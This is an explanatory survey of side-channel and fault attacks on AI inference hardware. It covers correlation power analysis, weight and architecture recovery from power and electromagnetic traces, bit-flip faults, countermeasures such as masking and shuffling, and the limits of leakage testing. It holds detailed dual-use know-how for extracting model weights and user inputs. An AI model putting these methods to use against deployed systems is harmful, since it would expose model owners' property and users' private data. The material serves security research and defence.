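# Side-channel and fault attacks on AI inference hardware, and protection of only some stages

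## What an AI accelerator computes and how it can leak

A side-channel attack extracts secrets from a computer by measuring how long its work takes or physical effects such as the current it draws. A fault attack disturbs the hardware so that it makes errors useful to the attacker. Cryptographers have studied both kinds of attack for decades on smart cards and other devices that hold secret keys. In roughly the last ten years, researchers have applied the same methods to accelerators, the chips or chip blocks built to run neural-network arithmetic quickly. Accelerators include graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and suitably configured field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits the user can rewire. Attackers may try to steal the network itself, which may have been expensive to train, or the data that users feed into it. Full protection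 adds a lot of overhead, so designers often protect only some parts of the computation.

### The stages of one inference

A neural network is a large formula containing numbers called weights, which training has set. Inference means running the finished formula on a new input. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function, a simple non-linear rule. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, the output is

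o = φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + b),

where the x are inputs, the w weights, b the bias and φ the activation function.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights 4 and −2, and a bias of 1. For inputs 3 and 5, the chip computes 4 × 3 = 12, adds −2 × 5 = −10 to get 2, and adds the bias to get 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For inputs 3 and 7, the sum is −1, so ReLU outputs 0. Multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running sum is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Most of an accelerator's arithmetic consists of MACs, and it performs many of them in parallel.

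A layer is a group of neurons at the same depth in the network. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the inputs, while a convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, called a kernel, across an image. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) examines a very small digit-recognition network, which takes 784 pixel values and has layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons, with 266,200 weights in total.

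Training usually produces fractional weights, which many devices then scale and round to small integers called quantised weights. With a scale of 0.05, for example, the chip stores a weight of 0.2 as 4 and a weight of −0.1 as −2. Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for use outside data centres, accepts only 8-bit weights, as Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note in *No TPU Left Behind*. Quantisation saves memory and energy. It also leaves an attacker fewer values to try, because an 8-bit weight can take only 256.

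An inference is a chain of stages. The accelerator loads a layer's weights, usually from a separate memory chip because they do not fit on the accelerator chip. It runs the multiply-accumulates, applies the activation function and passes the results to the next layer, often by writing them to that memory and reading them back. The last layer produces the output, such as one probability per digit in a digit classifier. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and this data dependence matters to both attackers and defenders.

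### Why the hardware leaks and how it errs

Digital circuits represent a bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Every wire has some capacitance, so raising its voltage takes charge from the power supply, and lowering it drains that charge to ground. A wire that keeps its value draws very little current. The current at any moment therefore depends on how many bits are changing, which depends on the data being processed.

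In the neuron above, the register that holds the running sum goes from 0 to 12 and then to 2. In binary these are 0000, 1100 and 0010, so two bits change at the first step and three at the second. If the first weight had been 5, the register would have gone from 0 to 15 and then to 5 (1111 and 0101), changing four bits and then two. Someone who knows the inputs and measures the current finely enough can tell the two weights apart. A rule like this, which links data to the expected signal, is called a leakage model. The usual models count either the 1 bits in a value or the bits that change between two values. Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses such a model to test guesses of a weight against many recorded traces.

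In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) divide the measured power draw into a part that depends on the data, a part that depends on the operation, a constant and noise. Only some of the data-dependent and operation-dependent power helps the attacker. The changing currents also produce electromagnetic fields, which a small probe held over the package can pick up from one region of the chip.

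A chip's run time leaks information about the data when the data determine which operations the chip executes. On some microcontrollers, a floating-point multiplication or a ReLU takes a different number of clock cycles for different values. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that accelerators mostly lack this weakness because their dedicated circuits finish in the same number of cycles whatever the value. Coarser timing information remains, such as the total time for a layer. Designs that skip multiplications by zero to save work bring back some data-dependent timing.

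An attacker can cause a fault by disrupting a computation in progress or by altering stored bits. To disrupt a computation, the attacker can shorten a clock cycle so that a register stores a circuit's output before the output has settled. A brief drop in the supply voltage has the same effect because it slows the circuit down. To alter stored bits, the attacker can use a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows.

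The harm an error does depends heavily on where it occurs. If the lowest bit of the stored weight 4 flips, the weight becomes 5 and the example neuron outputs 6 instead of 3. If the highest bit of the same 8-bit number flips, the weight becomes −124 and the output drops to 0. Networks tolerate small random errors fairly well, so attackers search for the most damaging bits. Lee and colleagues cite work in which 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a quantised network to random guessing, though finding those bits required full knowledge of the network. In another experiment the survey describes, attackers who knew nothing about the model cut its accuracy significantly by glitching 0.1% of clock cycles. A flipped weight also lasts longer than a glitched sum, because an inference chip does not normally rewrite its weights and every later request uses the corrupted value.

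### What attackers want and how they get near

An attacker may want to learn a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect), its weights, or its inputs, which can be medical images or other private data. The architecture and weights together give the attacker a working copy of the model. An attacker may also want to change the model's output. Fault attacks are mostly used for this, but comparing correct and faulty outputs can also reveal weights.

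These goals depend on one another. To test guesses of a weight, an attacker normally has to know the architecture and the inputs that the weight multiplies. Recovering an image from the first layer's power draw requires knowing enough of the architecture to tell when that layer runs, but not necessarily the weights. The secret is also far larger than a 128- or 256-bit cryptographic key. Lee and colleagues give this as one reason many attackers settle for the architecture, or for an input's class instead of its exact values.

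Attackers with physical access have achieved all four goals. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes the BarraCUDA attack, in which researchers placed an electromagnetic probe near the GPU of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. They recorded around 15 million traces over ten days and recovered weights and biases of convolutional layers. Others have read layer structure from power traces, reconstructed the outlines of simple images, and forced errors with glitches. Probing the wires to the memory chip can reveal the architecture even if all the data on them are encrypted, because the addresses remain visible. A block that the accelerator writes and then reads back marks the border between two layers. Researchers used such patterns to narrow the possible structures of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, to 24.

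The surveys differ on how serious a threat weight recovery is. Mohammadi and colleagues present recovery on commercial GPUs as an established threat. Lee and colleagues are more cautious. They write that many demonstrations struggle to recover inputs and weights accurately without very limiting assumptions, and they describe an attempt on a commercial edge accelerator as only partly successful. An attack using ten days of chosen inputs on one device is a serious result, but it is little evidence that an attacker could quickly steal weights from an unfamiliar chip.

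An antenna at some distance gives the attacker much less useful information than a probe on the package, because it receives the emissions of many circuits at once. Experiments by Brosch and colleagues, discussed below, suggest that individual weights are hard to recover from such a mixed signal on a parallel chip. Coarse features such as the sequence of layers are a more plausible target.

An attacker who shares a machine with the victim may not need physical access. In the Cache Telepathy attack, which Mohammadi and colleagues also describe, a program on the same processor observed which parts of a shared mathematics library the victim was using. This reduced the number of possible architectures for the image classifier VGG-16 from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16. On a shared GPU, attackers have inferred a model's layers from the delays when the chip switches between users. A tenant of a shared FPGA can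 build a circuit that senses the common supply voltage, which researchers have used to recover another tenant's inputs, or one that disturbs the voltage and corrupts the other tenant's results.

A client connecting over a network sees only its own requests, the answers and how long they take. Kurian and colleagues mention attacks that extract weights from online services through carefully structured queries. These attacks use the answers, so hardware countermeasures don't stop them. The only side channel available to such a client is timing. Researchers have used run time to predict the class that an embedded neural network assigned to an input, when the neural network skipped multiplications by zero. A remote client would have to detect the same differences in run time despite the connection's delays.

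### Countermeasures and how engineers test them

Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares, so that no single share depends on the secret. If the chip computes modulo 16, for example, the weight 4 can be split into 9 and 11, since 9 + 11 = 20, which leaves the remainder 4. At the next inference, the shares might be 2 and 2, or 15 and 5. The chip can multiply each share by an input separately. With the shares 9 and 11 and the input 3, the products are 27 and 33, which reduce to 11 and 1 and add up to 12, the correct result. The activation function ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the weighted sum, which can't be determined from either share alone. Designers therefore often switch to Boolean masking for this step, which combines shares bit by bit with exclusive-or, but the conversion requires extra circuitry.

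A design has first-order security if no single intermediate value reveals anything about the secret. Masking with two shares aims only for this. An attacker can take a measurement as the chip handles each share and multiply the two measurements together, and the product can again depend on the secret. *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) describes first-order leakage as lying in the mean of the traces, and masking as forcing the attacker to use their variance and covariance. Such higher-order attacks usually need many more traces, because the product contains the noise of both measurements.

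Hiding weakens the link between the values and the signal without splitting the values. Designers can build balanced logic, in which the same number of bits switches whatever the data, add noise, or insert random delays (jitter) so that the same operation happens at a different time in each trace. None of these methods removes the link entirely. An attacker who can repeat the measurement can average out much of the noise, so hiding protects largely by increasing the number of traces an attack requires.

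Shuffling is a form of hiding that runs independent operations in a random order. A neuron can add its products in any order and get the same sum, apart from small rounding differences in floating-point arithmetic. In the implementation that Mikulec and colleagues tested, the processor picks a new random order for all 784 of a neuron's multiply-accumulates at each inference, so any given weight has a 1 in 784 chance of being used at a given position. Kurian and colleagues object that this kind of shuffling assumes that operations run one after another, which is not how GPUs and TPUs work.

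The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance in a trace caused by the data under attack, divided by the variance caused by everything else, including the rest of the chip. Brosch and colleagues built an array of MAC units on an FPGA, each multiplying the same input by a different weight, and measured the power of the whole device. With one unit running, about 20,000 traces were enough to identify its first two weights. With eight or more units in parallel, they could not recover any weight from 100,000 traces. In their noise-free simulations, the limit was about 15 units. Parallel hardware thus hides the weights to some extent without an added countermeasure, though mainly against measurements of the whole chip. The same results imply that a local probe that picks up four units or fewer could still recover weights.

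The standard leakage test, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), asks whether traces depend on the data at all, without trying to recover a secret. The tester records one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. At each point in time a Welch t-test then compares the two averages:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the mean, s² the variance and n the number of traces in each set. An absolute value above 4.5 counts as leakage. If there were no difference between the means, a single point would exceed that limit by chance about 7 times in a million.

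### What a passed leakage test leaves open

The 99.999% confidence associated with the t-test's threshold of 4.5 describes how rarely the test raises a false alarm at one point. It isn't the probability that a device which passed is safe, though *POLARIS* (2025), a paper on reducing power leakage, states that an implementation counts as protected with 99.999% confidence if t stays within 4.5. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, objected to treating the test as pass or fail at all, partly because its users rarely define what "safe" means.

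A pass applies only to the inputs and number of traces used, as *Rosita++* (2021) points out. If a real difference exists, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a value of 3 at 10,000 traces becomes about 6 at 40,000. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) also warns that averaging over a whole run can hide leakage confined to a few clock cycles, and that a first-order test can miss higher-order leakage.

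Mikulec and colleagues showed that a shuffled neural network can pass the t-test and still leak usable information. They ran one neuron of the network on a microcontroller and took 25,000 traces for each of the test's two sets. In one setting, t stayed below 4.5 throughout, but an Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, exceeded its limit at three points. Using the two strongest peaks from that test, they ran a second-order CPA with 50,000 traces and identified the exponent byte of a weight. This byte places the weight's magnitude between 0.0625 and 0.125 but doesn't reveal its sign or exact value. The attack had to distinguish only 14 possible exponents, because they assumed that the weight lay between −0.5 and 0.5 on a grid of 0.0001.

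Leakage tests can also raise false alarms. Mikulec and colleagues tested 108,300 points in each trace. At a false-alarm rate of 7 in a million per point, a device that does not leak would produce roughly 0.7 false alarms per test on average. The same calculation applies to the three points from the Anderson-Darling test, so the successful CPA is stronger evidence of a leak than the alarms are. Even a genuine alarm shows only that the trace depends on some data, which may not be the secret the designer set out to protect.

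### Why designers protect only some stages

Partial protection means applying a countermeasure to some stages while the others run without it or with a weaker one. Designers do this mainly to save hardware and power. Lee and colleagues estimate that many masked and shuffled accelerators need around twice the area and power of an unprotected one, or more, to run at the same speed. These designs also need a steady supply of random bits. Encrypting and checking all memory traffic can also slow an accelerator down, because the cryptographic circuits have to keep pace with the memory. Some designers therefore encrypt only a few important weights, so that anyone who reads the rest cannot rebuild a network of comparable accuracy. The remaining weights and all the intermediate results stay readable.

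The Edge TPU runs a limited set of operations, and its buyers cannot add masked circuits or conditional instructions. Kurian and colleagues worked around this by training several interchangeable versions of a layer's weights and choosing one at random for each inference. For convolutional layers, the chip has to compute every version and multiply the unwanted results by zero. On EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S, an image classifier, inference took 3.17 times as long even though they protected only the two layers that earlier researchers had attacked, with three versions each.

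The paper's measurements show that protecting some layers can also affect leakage in others. In EfficientNet, the highest t-values of the two protected layers fell by 71.4% and 48.8%. Those of later, unprotected layers fell by 53.7% to 76.9%, because randomised results from the protected layers flowed into them. In a small digit-recognition network, protecting both layers cut the second layer's peak from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only from 155 to 152. The paper attributes the small change in the first layer to the inputs, which the method does not protect. A stronger setting brought most of the second layer's t-values below 4.5, while the first layer still peaked at 42. However, that run used 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the earlier one. The t-value for a real difference grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a value of 4 at 20,000 traces would become about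 9 at 100,000.

Dependence between stages can also help the attacker. Suppose that a designer masks the multiplications of the example neuron perfectly but leaves its output readable. The attacker reads 3 for the inputs 3 and 5, then raises the first input to 4 and reads 7. The difference between the outputs is the first weight, 4, which the attacker has learned without measuring the masked circuit. In a partially protected design, a low t-value at the protected stage is therefore weak evidence of security by itself. An evaluation also has to consider what an attacker can learn about that stage from the unprotected ones around it, and how much effort this takes.

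## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic traces

On most devices a neuron's outputs stay inside the chip or its memory, so an attacker cannot find the weights by comparing outputs and has to infer them from the current the chip draws or the electromagnetic field it emits. The usual method is correlation power analysis (CPA), which cryptographers devised to extract secret keys. Researchers have used it on neural networks in microcontrollers, FPGAs and small GPUs, with between about a thousand and 20 million traces.

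### How correlation power analysis works

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, set out the attack in five steps:

1. The attacker generates a set of random inputs.
2. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker calculates what the neuron's running sum would be for each input, by adding guess × input to the sum that was there before.
3. The attacker feeds the inputs to the device and records a trace for each.
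4. A leakage model turns every calculated sum into a predicted signal, and a statistic measures how well each guess's predictions fit the traces.
5. The attacker keeps the guess that fits best.

The statistic is usually Pearson's correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where hᵢ is the predicted signal for input i, tᵢ is the measured signal at one moment of the trace, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. It equals 1 if the two rise and fall together along a straight line, and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. Because r ignores the overall level and scale of the signal, the attacker doesn't need to know how much current one extra bit draws, or how much the rest of the chip draws all the time. The attacker calculates r for every moment in the trace, since the right guess stands out only when the chip is handling that value.

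Suppose the true weight is 5, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the measured signal equals the number of 1 bits in the value the chip stores. The table compares the correct guess with a guess of 10, first for the product alone and then for a running sum that already held 1. Each cell gives the stored value, its binary form and its number of 1 bits.

| Input | Product, guess 5 | Product, guess 10 | Sum, guess 5 | Sum, guess 10 |
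|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 = 101: 2 | 10 = 1010: 2 | 6 = 110: 2 | 11 = 1011: 3 |
| 2 | 10 = 1010: 2 | 20 = 10100: 2 | 11 = 1011: 3 | 21 = 10101: 3 |
| 3 | 15 = 1111: 4 | 30 = 11110: 4 | 16 = 10000: 1 | 31 = 11111: 5 |
| 4 | 20 = 10100: 2 | 40 = 101000: 2 | 21 = 10101: 3 | 41 = 101001: 3 |

On the bare products, both guesses predict 2, 2, 4, 2, so the attacker cannot choose between them. More inputs would not help, because doubling a binary number only moves its digits one place to the left. With the running sum, the chip's signal is 2, 3, 1, 3. Guess 5 predicts exactly this and has a correlation of 1, while guess 10 predicts 3, 3, 5, 3 and has a correlation of −0.87. With so few inputs, some wrong guesses still correlate strongly, such as 1, at 0.90. Real attacks use many more traces to rule out such guesses and average out noise.

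The same problem arises in hardware. Brosch and colleagues found in simulations that the predicted signals for the first products of two different weights can correlate perfectly, and that later running sums separate the weights better. On their FPGA, they could not recover the first weight from its product even with a single MAC unit running, because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment, which dominated the signal. They instead attacked the second running sum, which depends on two unknown 8-bit weights, so they had to test 65,536 pairs. The correct pair had a correlation of about 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the best wrong pair. Once the attacker knows the first two weights, each further weight of that neuron requires only 256 guesses.

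### The first attacks on microcontrollers

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were the first to reverse-engineer neural networks in this way from measurements on real embedded chips. A version of the work, usually called CSI NN, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. Their main target was the ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller whose package they opened to place an electromagnetic probe close to the chip. They then repeated the attack on an ARM Cortex-M3, a 32-bit microcontroller running at 84 MHz. Both chips ran small fully connected networks without countermeasures and performed one multiplication at a time, so no parallel MACs obscured the signal.

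The number of 1 bits was a good leakage model for the ATmega328P because the chip sets its data bus to all zeros before every instruction, so the number of wires that change equals the number of 1 bits in the next value. The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, each with a sign bit, 8 exponent bits that give the power of two, and 23 fraction bits that give the digits. Each weight could take about 4.3 billion values, too many to test conveniently. Batina and colleagues therefore assumed that the weights lay between −5 and 5 and searched in steps of 0.01. They also recovered the fraction separately from the sign and exponent, which left about 500 candidates for the fraction. The 8-bit chip stored each number as four separate bytes, which they could attack one at a time.

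In these tests, Batina and colleagues used 1,000 traces per test and could recover weights such as 2.43 to a precision of about 0.01. In one case the attack chose the wrong bits but still returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. They point out that weights are easier targets than cryptographic keys in this respect, since a slightly wrong weight is still useful. The Cortex-M3 required about twice as many measurements, which added roughly 20 seconds.

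The attackers identified activation functions by how long they took. ReLU needed about 6 microseconds on average, and softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, about 814. They counted neurons from a repeating pattern in the trace. To decide whether a neuron belonged to the current layer or the next one, they ran CPA twice, once with the current layer's inputs and once with the outputs of the neurons already recovered. The correct set of inputs gives the higher correlation.

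If the weights are public, the same attack can recover an input, because the first layer multiplies that input by many known weights during one inference. Batina and colleagues split a single trace into these multiplications and found that 20 or more were enough to recover the input reliably.

### From one weight to the whole network

In CPA, the attacker has to recover a neuron's weights in the order the chip uses them, because each running sum contains all the products before it. The attacker also has to work through the layers in order. The second layer's inputs are unknown at the start, but the attacker can calculate them for every recorded trace after recovering the first layer's weights, biases and activation function. The second layer is then a known-input problem like the first, and the attacker can continue this way through the network.

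Testing ten 8-bit weights one after another takes at most 2,560 guesses, whereas testing every combination of them would take up to 2⁸⁰. Batina and colleagues reuse the same traces for every layer and estimate that the work grows linearly with the size of the network. The order in which layers are attacked also matters to a designer who can protect only some of them. If the first layer's weights stay hidden and its outputs cannot be read, an attacker does not know the inputs needed to attack the second layer, even if that layer is unprotected.

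If the attacker accepts a wrong weight, all later running sums of that neuron are wrong. With 8-bit integers, the attacker may notice this because no guess for the next weight stands out. Small errors in floating-point weights are harder to notice. Rounding to steps of 0.01 leaves an error of up to 0.005 in each weight. For a neuron with 784 inputs, all equal to 1, the errors would typically add up to about 0.08 if they were independent, but could reach almost 4 if they all had the same sign. The attacker then uses these inaccurate outputs to make predictions for the next layer. The predicted high-order bits are mostly right but the low-order bits are close to random, which lowers the correlation and makes further errors more likely.

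*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists error propagation, ReLU and the recovery of biases among the limitations that later researchers found in the approach of Batina and colleagues. ReLU causes difficulty because it turns many outputs into zero. When the next layer multiplies a zero by a weight, the product is zero whatever the weight is, so the trace contains no information about the weight. Recovering weights that rarely receive a non-zero input therefore takes many more traces.

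### Ambiguities and exact recovery

Floating-point arithmetic has a close counterpart to the tie between 5 and 10. Halving a floating-point number lowers its exponent by one and leaves its fraction bits unchanged. Multiplying the same input by a weight and by half that weight therefore gives products that differ only in a few exponent bits. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Guess My Weight* when they tried to recover all 32 bits of a weight from a Cortex-M4 microcontroller.

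The researchers used a template attack, in which the attacker first studies a device of the same type with known weights. They recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights and sorted them by the number of 1 bits in the first product. For each number of 1 bits, they calculated the average signal at five moments in the trace. In the attack itself, each guess at a weight gives a predicted number of 1 bits for every trace, and the attacker adds up how probable the measured signals are under those predictions. Unlike correlation, this method also uses the absolute level of the signal. This helps distinguish weights that differ by a power of two, because their predictions may differ by a nearly constant amount.

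The attack targeted a weight of 1.43. A first search of 40,001 values between −2 and 2 produced six candidates: one very close to 1.43, one close to −1.43, and others close to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the true weight. A finer search came within 33 representable numbers of the right value, and a last search over 22,550 exact values found it. In one sequence of traces, the true weight outscored its 1,024 nearest neighbours after 7 traces, but it took 446 traces to outscore the candidates that differed from it by a power-of-two factor. Over 100 random selections of traces, the attack recovered all 32 bits 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

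This shows that a floating-point weight can be recovered exactly, which would remove one source of accumulating error. But the attack recovered only one weight, the first in the network, which was multiplied by an input the attacker chose. Fillo and colleagues built the templates on the same board they attacked, so differences between chips did not affect the result. They leave deeper layers to future work.

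An attacker who wants a working copy can tolerate some ambiguity in the recovered weights. If a neuron uses ReLU, doubling all its weights and its bias doubles its output, and halving the next layer's weights for that output cancels the change. The earlier example neuron, with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1, outputs 3 for the inputs 3 and 5. With weights 8 and −4 and bias 2, it outputs 6, and halving the following weight gives the same product. An attacker who gets all of a neuron's weights and its bias wrong by the same factor can therefore still end up with a correct network, because CPA on the next layer will favour weights that compensate. If the attacker halves only the first weight, the sum becomes 6 − 10 + 1 = −3 and ReLU outputs 0 instead of 3, which no change to the next layer can repair. Sigmoid and tanh, two activation functions that flatten out for large values, also do not allow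 errors in scale to be compensated this way.

On chips with 8-bit weights, the weights are exact integers, but the chip rescales each layer's sums before passing them on. The attacker therefore also has to find the scale factors and biases to calculate the next layer's inputs.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

GPUs are much harder targets because they run many threads at once and do not always schedule them at the same time. In *BarraCUDA* (2023, published at USENIX Security in 2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered a neural network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel, to their knowledge for the first time. They attacked the Jetson Nano, whose GPU has 128 cores, and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, whose GPU has 1,024. On both devices, they removed the heatsink and placed the probe between capacitors near the chip.

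The attack works because even a GPU cannot calculate a long weighted sum in one step. It stores partial sums along the way, each adding the products of only one or a few weights. Horvath and colleagues disassembled the code that NVIDIA's software generates to find out which weights enter each partial sum. They then ran the same network architecture with their own weights, keeping one weight fixed in one set of traces and varying it at random in another. They used the leakage t-test described above to find when the chip was using that weight.

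The two chips differ in how many unknown weights they combine at once. The Jetson Nano used 16-bit floating-point weights and kept its partial sums separate enough for the attack to target one weight at a time. Each weight had 35,330 candidate values between −5 and 5, the range that contains most weights of trained networks. The Orin Nano used 8-bit weights, but a single instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the sum. If all four inputs are non-zero, the attacker has to guess four weights together, with 2³² combinations instead of 256. In the first layer of the test network, only one of the four weights mattered. For a separate fully connected layer with 784 inputs, the attack set three out of every four inputs to zero so that only one weight in each group affected the sum. All 512 neurons in that layer receive the same inputs, so the same traces could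 be used to recover the weights of every neuron.

Horvath and colleagues attacked a version of the image classifier EfficientNet with random weights. They report recovering 9,564 parameters from two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano. Some of the 16-bit parameters required up to 20 million traces. The 8-bit weights required about 300,000 on average and at most 3 million. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the newer Orin Nano, and aligning the traces added a day or two in each case.

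On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped after the first layer because the next one combined four unknown weights at a time. An attacker cannot set a deeper layer's inputs directly, but could wait for traces in which ReLU has set three of the four inputs to zero. A zero input makes the weight it multiplies harder to recover, but three zeros would isolate the fourth weight. Horvath and colleagues also propose solving equations to find network inputs that produce the desired zeros, but leave open whether this works in practice for deeper layers. They did not recover the Orin Nano's biases, which are 32-bit numbers and so also have 2³² candidates.

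One suggested low-overhead countermeasure is to start the running sum from the secret bias. Normally the sum starts at zero and the chip adds the bias at the end. On a chip with 16-bit weights, starting from the bias would force an attacker to guess the bias and the first weight together, raising the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². The result of the calculation would stay the same, apart from possible rounding differences. This doesn't protect the later weights by itself, because an attacker who finds the first pair can continue one weight at a time.

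### What limits the attack on large chips

Parallel MACs are the most direct obstacle to recovering weights. Brosch and colleagues measured a limit of eight units in an array where every unit multiplies the same input, so the signals from neighbouring units resembled the signal under attack. Collecting more traces averages out random noise but not this interference. In the simulations, the lowest usable SNR averaged about 0.045. Brosch and colleagues also describe an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights only from kernels with one input and one output channel.

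Horvath and colleagues, however, recovered weights from a GPU with 1,024 cores. This may be because a GPU running a convolution also works on different parts of the image at once. Those parts hold different values, so their contributions to the trace are more like independent noise, which averages out over many traces. The limit of eight units therefore applies to one arrangement of MACs, and a designer cannot assume that a chip with more of them is safe.

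Aligning the traces is also harder. CPA compares the same moment in every trace, but the Jetson chips' clocks drift and their threads do not always run at the same time. Horvath and colleagues tried stretching and compressing whole traces to match, which helped them find the relevant moments but weakened the leakage. For the attack itself, they shifted each original trace to line up the short section where a weight leaks, and had to repeat this for each weight. Mohammadi and colleagues add that compilers, mixed number formats and varying input sizes change how a network runs, which makes it harder to apply what an attacker has learned from one set-up to another.

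All of this work grows in proportion to the number of weights. Horvath and colleagues needed about six minutes of computing for each 16-bit weight once the traces were aligned, or 40 days for 9,564 weights processed one after another. At that rate, a billion weights would take about 11,400 years on one machine, or just over a year on 10,000. The calculation splits easily between machines, so computing alone would not stop a very well-funded attacker. The measurements are also large, with 8 trillion samples for the first layer alone (20 million traces of 400,000 samples each). Horvath and colleagues write that recovering their complete network was beyond their resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. They did not demonstrate this, and the estimate assumes that errors remain small enough through all the layers.

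The paper only describes how an attack on data-centre GPUs might proceed. The attacker would have to locate the many blocks of cores on the chip, check each for a useful signal and perhaps record with several probes at once. In tests on the Orin Nano, processing 16 inputs together raised the number of traces needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000, but the attacker knew all 16 inputs. On a commercial service, the other inputs in a batch may come from other users, and a large model may run across several chips.

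*Kraken* (2026) comes closest to the hardware that runs large language models. It reports a proof of concept that detected electromagnetic leakage from an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, while it ran a language model. The leakage was detectable in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. Detecting leakage is a much weaker result than recovering weights. None of these experiments has extracted the weights of a complete large language model or any weights from a data-centre GPU.

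*Kraken* points out that an attacker needs only a subset of the weights in many practical settings. For instance, if a company adapts a public model by training a small set of additional weights, only those are secret, and the attacker can download the rest. Other attackers may not want the weights at all. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) targets the text users enter and the words the model produces.

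## Identifying a model's architecture from electromagnetic emissions

Attackers who want a model's weights first need its architecture. Batina and colleagues worked out the architecture of small networks with a probe held directly over a microcontroller. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) presents ModelSpy, an attack that works from across a room, using an antenna and a radio receiver that fit in a backpack. The attack requires no software on the victim's computer.

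### How memory accesses modulate a GPU's emissions

Several parts of a GPU oscillate all the time, including the clock of its memory chips and the regulators that control its voltage. They radiate constantly, like an AM radio station's carrier wave when nobody is speaking. Reading or writing memory changes the strength of this radiation. Xiao and colleagues describe the emitted signal as a product,

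s(t) = c(t) · m(t), with m(t) = Σ Aⱼ u(t − tⱼ),

where c is the carrier and m the memory activity. The function u jumps from 0 to 1, so that memory access j adds a step of size Aⱼ at time tⱼ. The receiver removes the carrier and leaves an approximation of m.

Layers use memory in different ways, so the electromagnetic signal often rises or falls when one layer ends and the next begins. A convolution uses each value it loads in many multiplications. ReLU reads a value, does almost no arithmetic and writes the result back. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, reads several values for each one it writes.

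The tested GPUs' memory clocks ran above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's range. However, the emissions spread over a wide band, and Xiao and colleagues could detect the same inference anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. They chose 5 GHz, just below the frequencies that Wi-Fi uses. GPU manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly to reduce interference with other devices, but this only spreads the emissions out.

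### From a recording to a list of layers

ModelSpy's receiver takes 8 million samples per second. Software removes short spikes and averages every 800 samples into one, leaving 10,000 per second. Each remaining sample covers more than 100,000 GPU clock cycles. At this resolution, the trace can show where a layer begins and ends but not a single multiply-accumulate, so ModelSpy recovers the architecture and not the weights.

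A neural network then assigns a layer type to every sample, using the whole recording because a short stretch can be ambiguous. If it labels one run of samples as convolution, the next as ReLU and the next as max pooling, the attacker infers three layers in that order. Additional small networks estimate each layer's settings, such as the kernel size of a convolution. They make one estimate for each sample in the layer, and the attack uses the most common one.

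An attacker cannot record every possible architecture in advance, because even with only five layer types, a network of 100 layers has 5¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁷⁰. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained ModelSpy to recognise individual layers in context. They first trained it on the memory activity of 2,300 networks run on their own GPUs, which they recorded with NVIDIA's profiling software because it also shows which layer is running. They then refined it on radio recordings of 260 other networks. ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of samples correctly, and 92.5% when trained without the memory recordings.

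### Accuracy at a distance and through walls

Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on five consumer GPUs: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The task was to identify 260 previously unseen networks. Some were variants of well-known image classifiers and of the language model BERT, and others were random combinations of layers. In the main test, the antenna was one metre away. For the tests of distance, walls and interference, they used only the RTX 3060 Ti and 100 networks per condition.

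| Test | Samples with the correct layer type | Correct layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPUs, 1 m | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, no wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 m | 42.3% | – |

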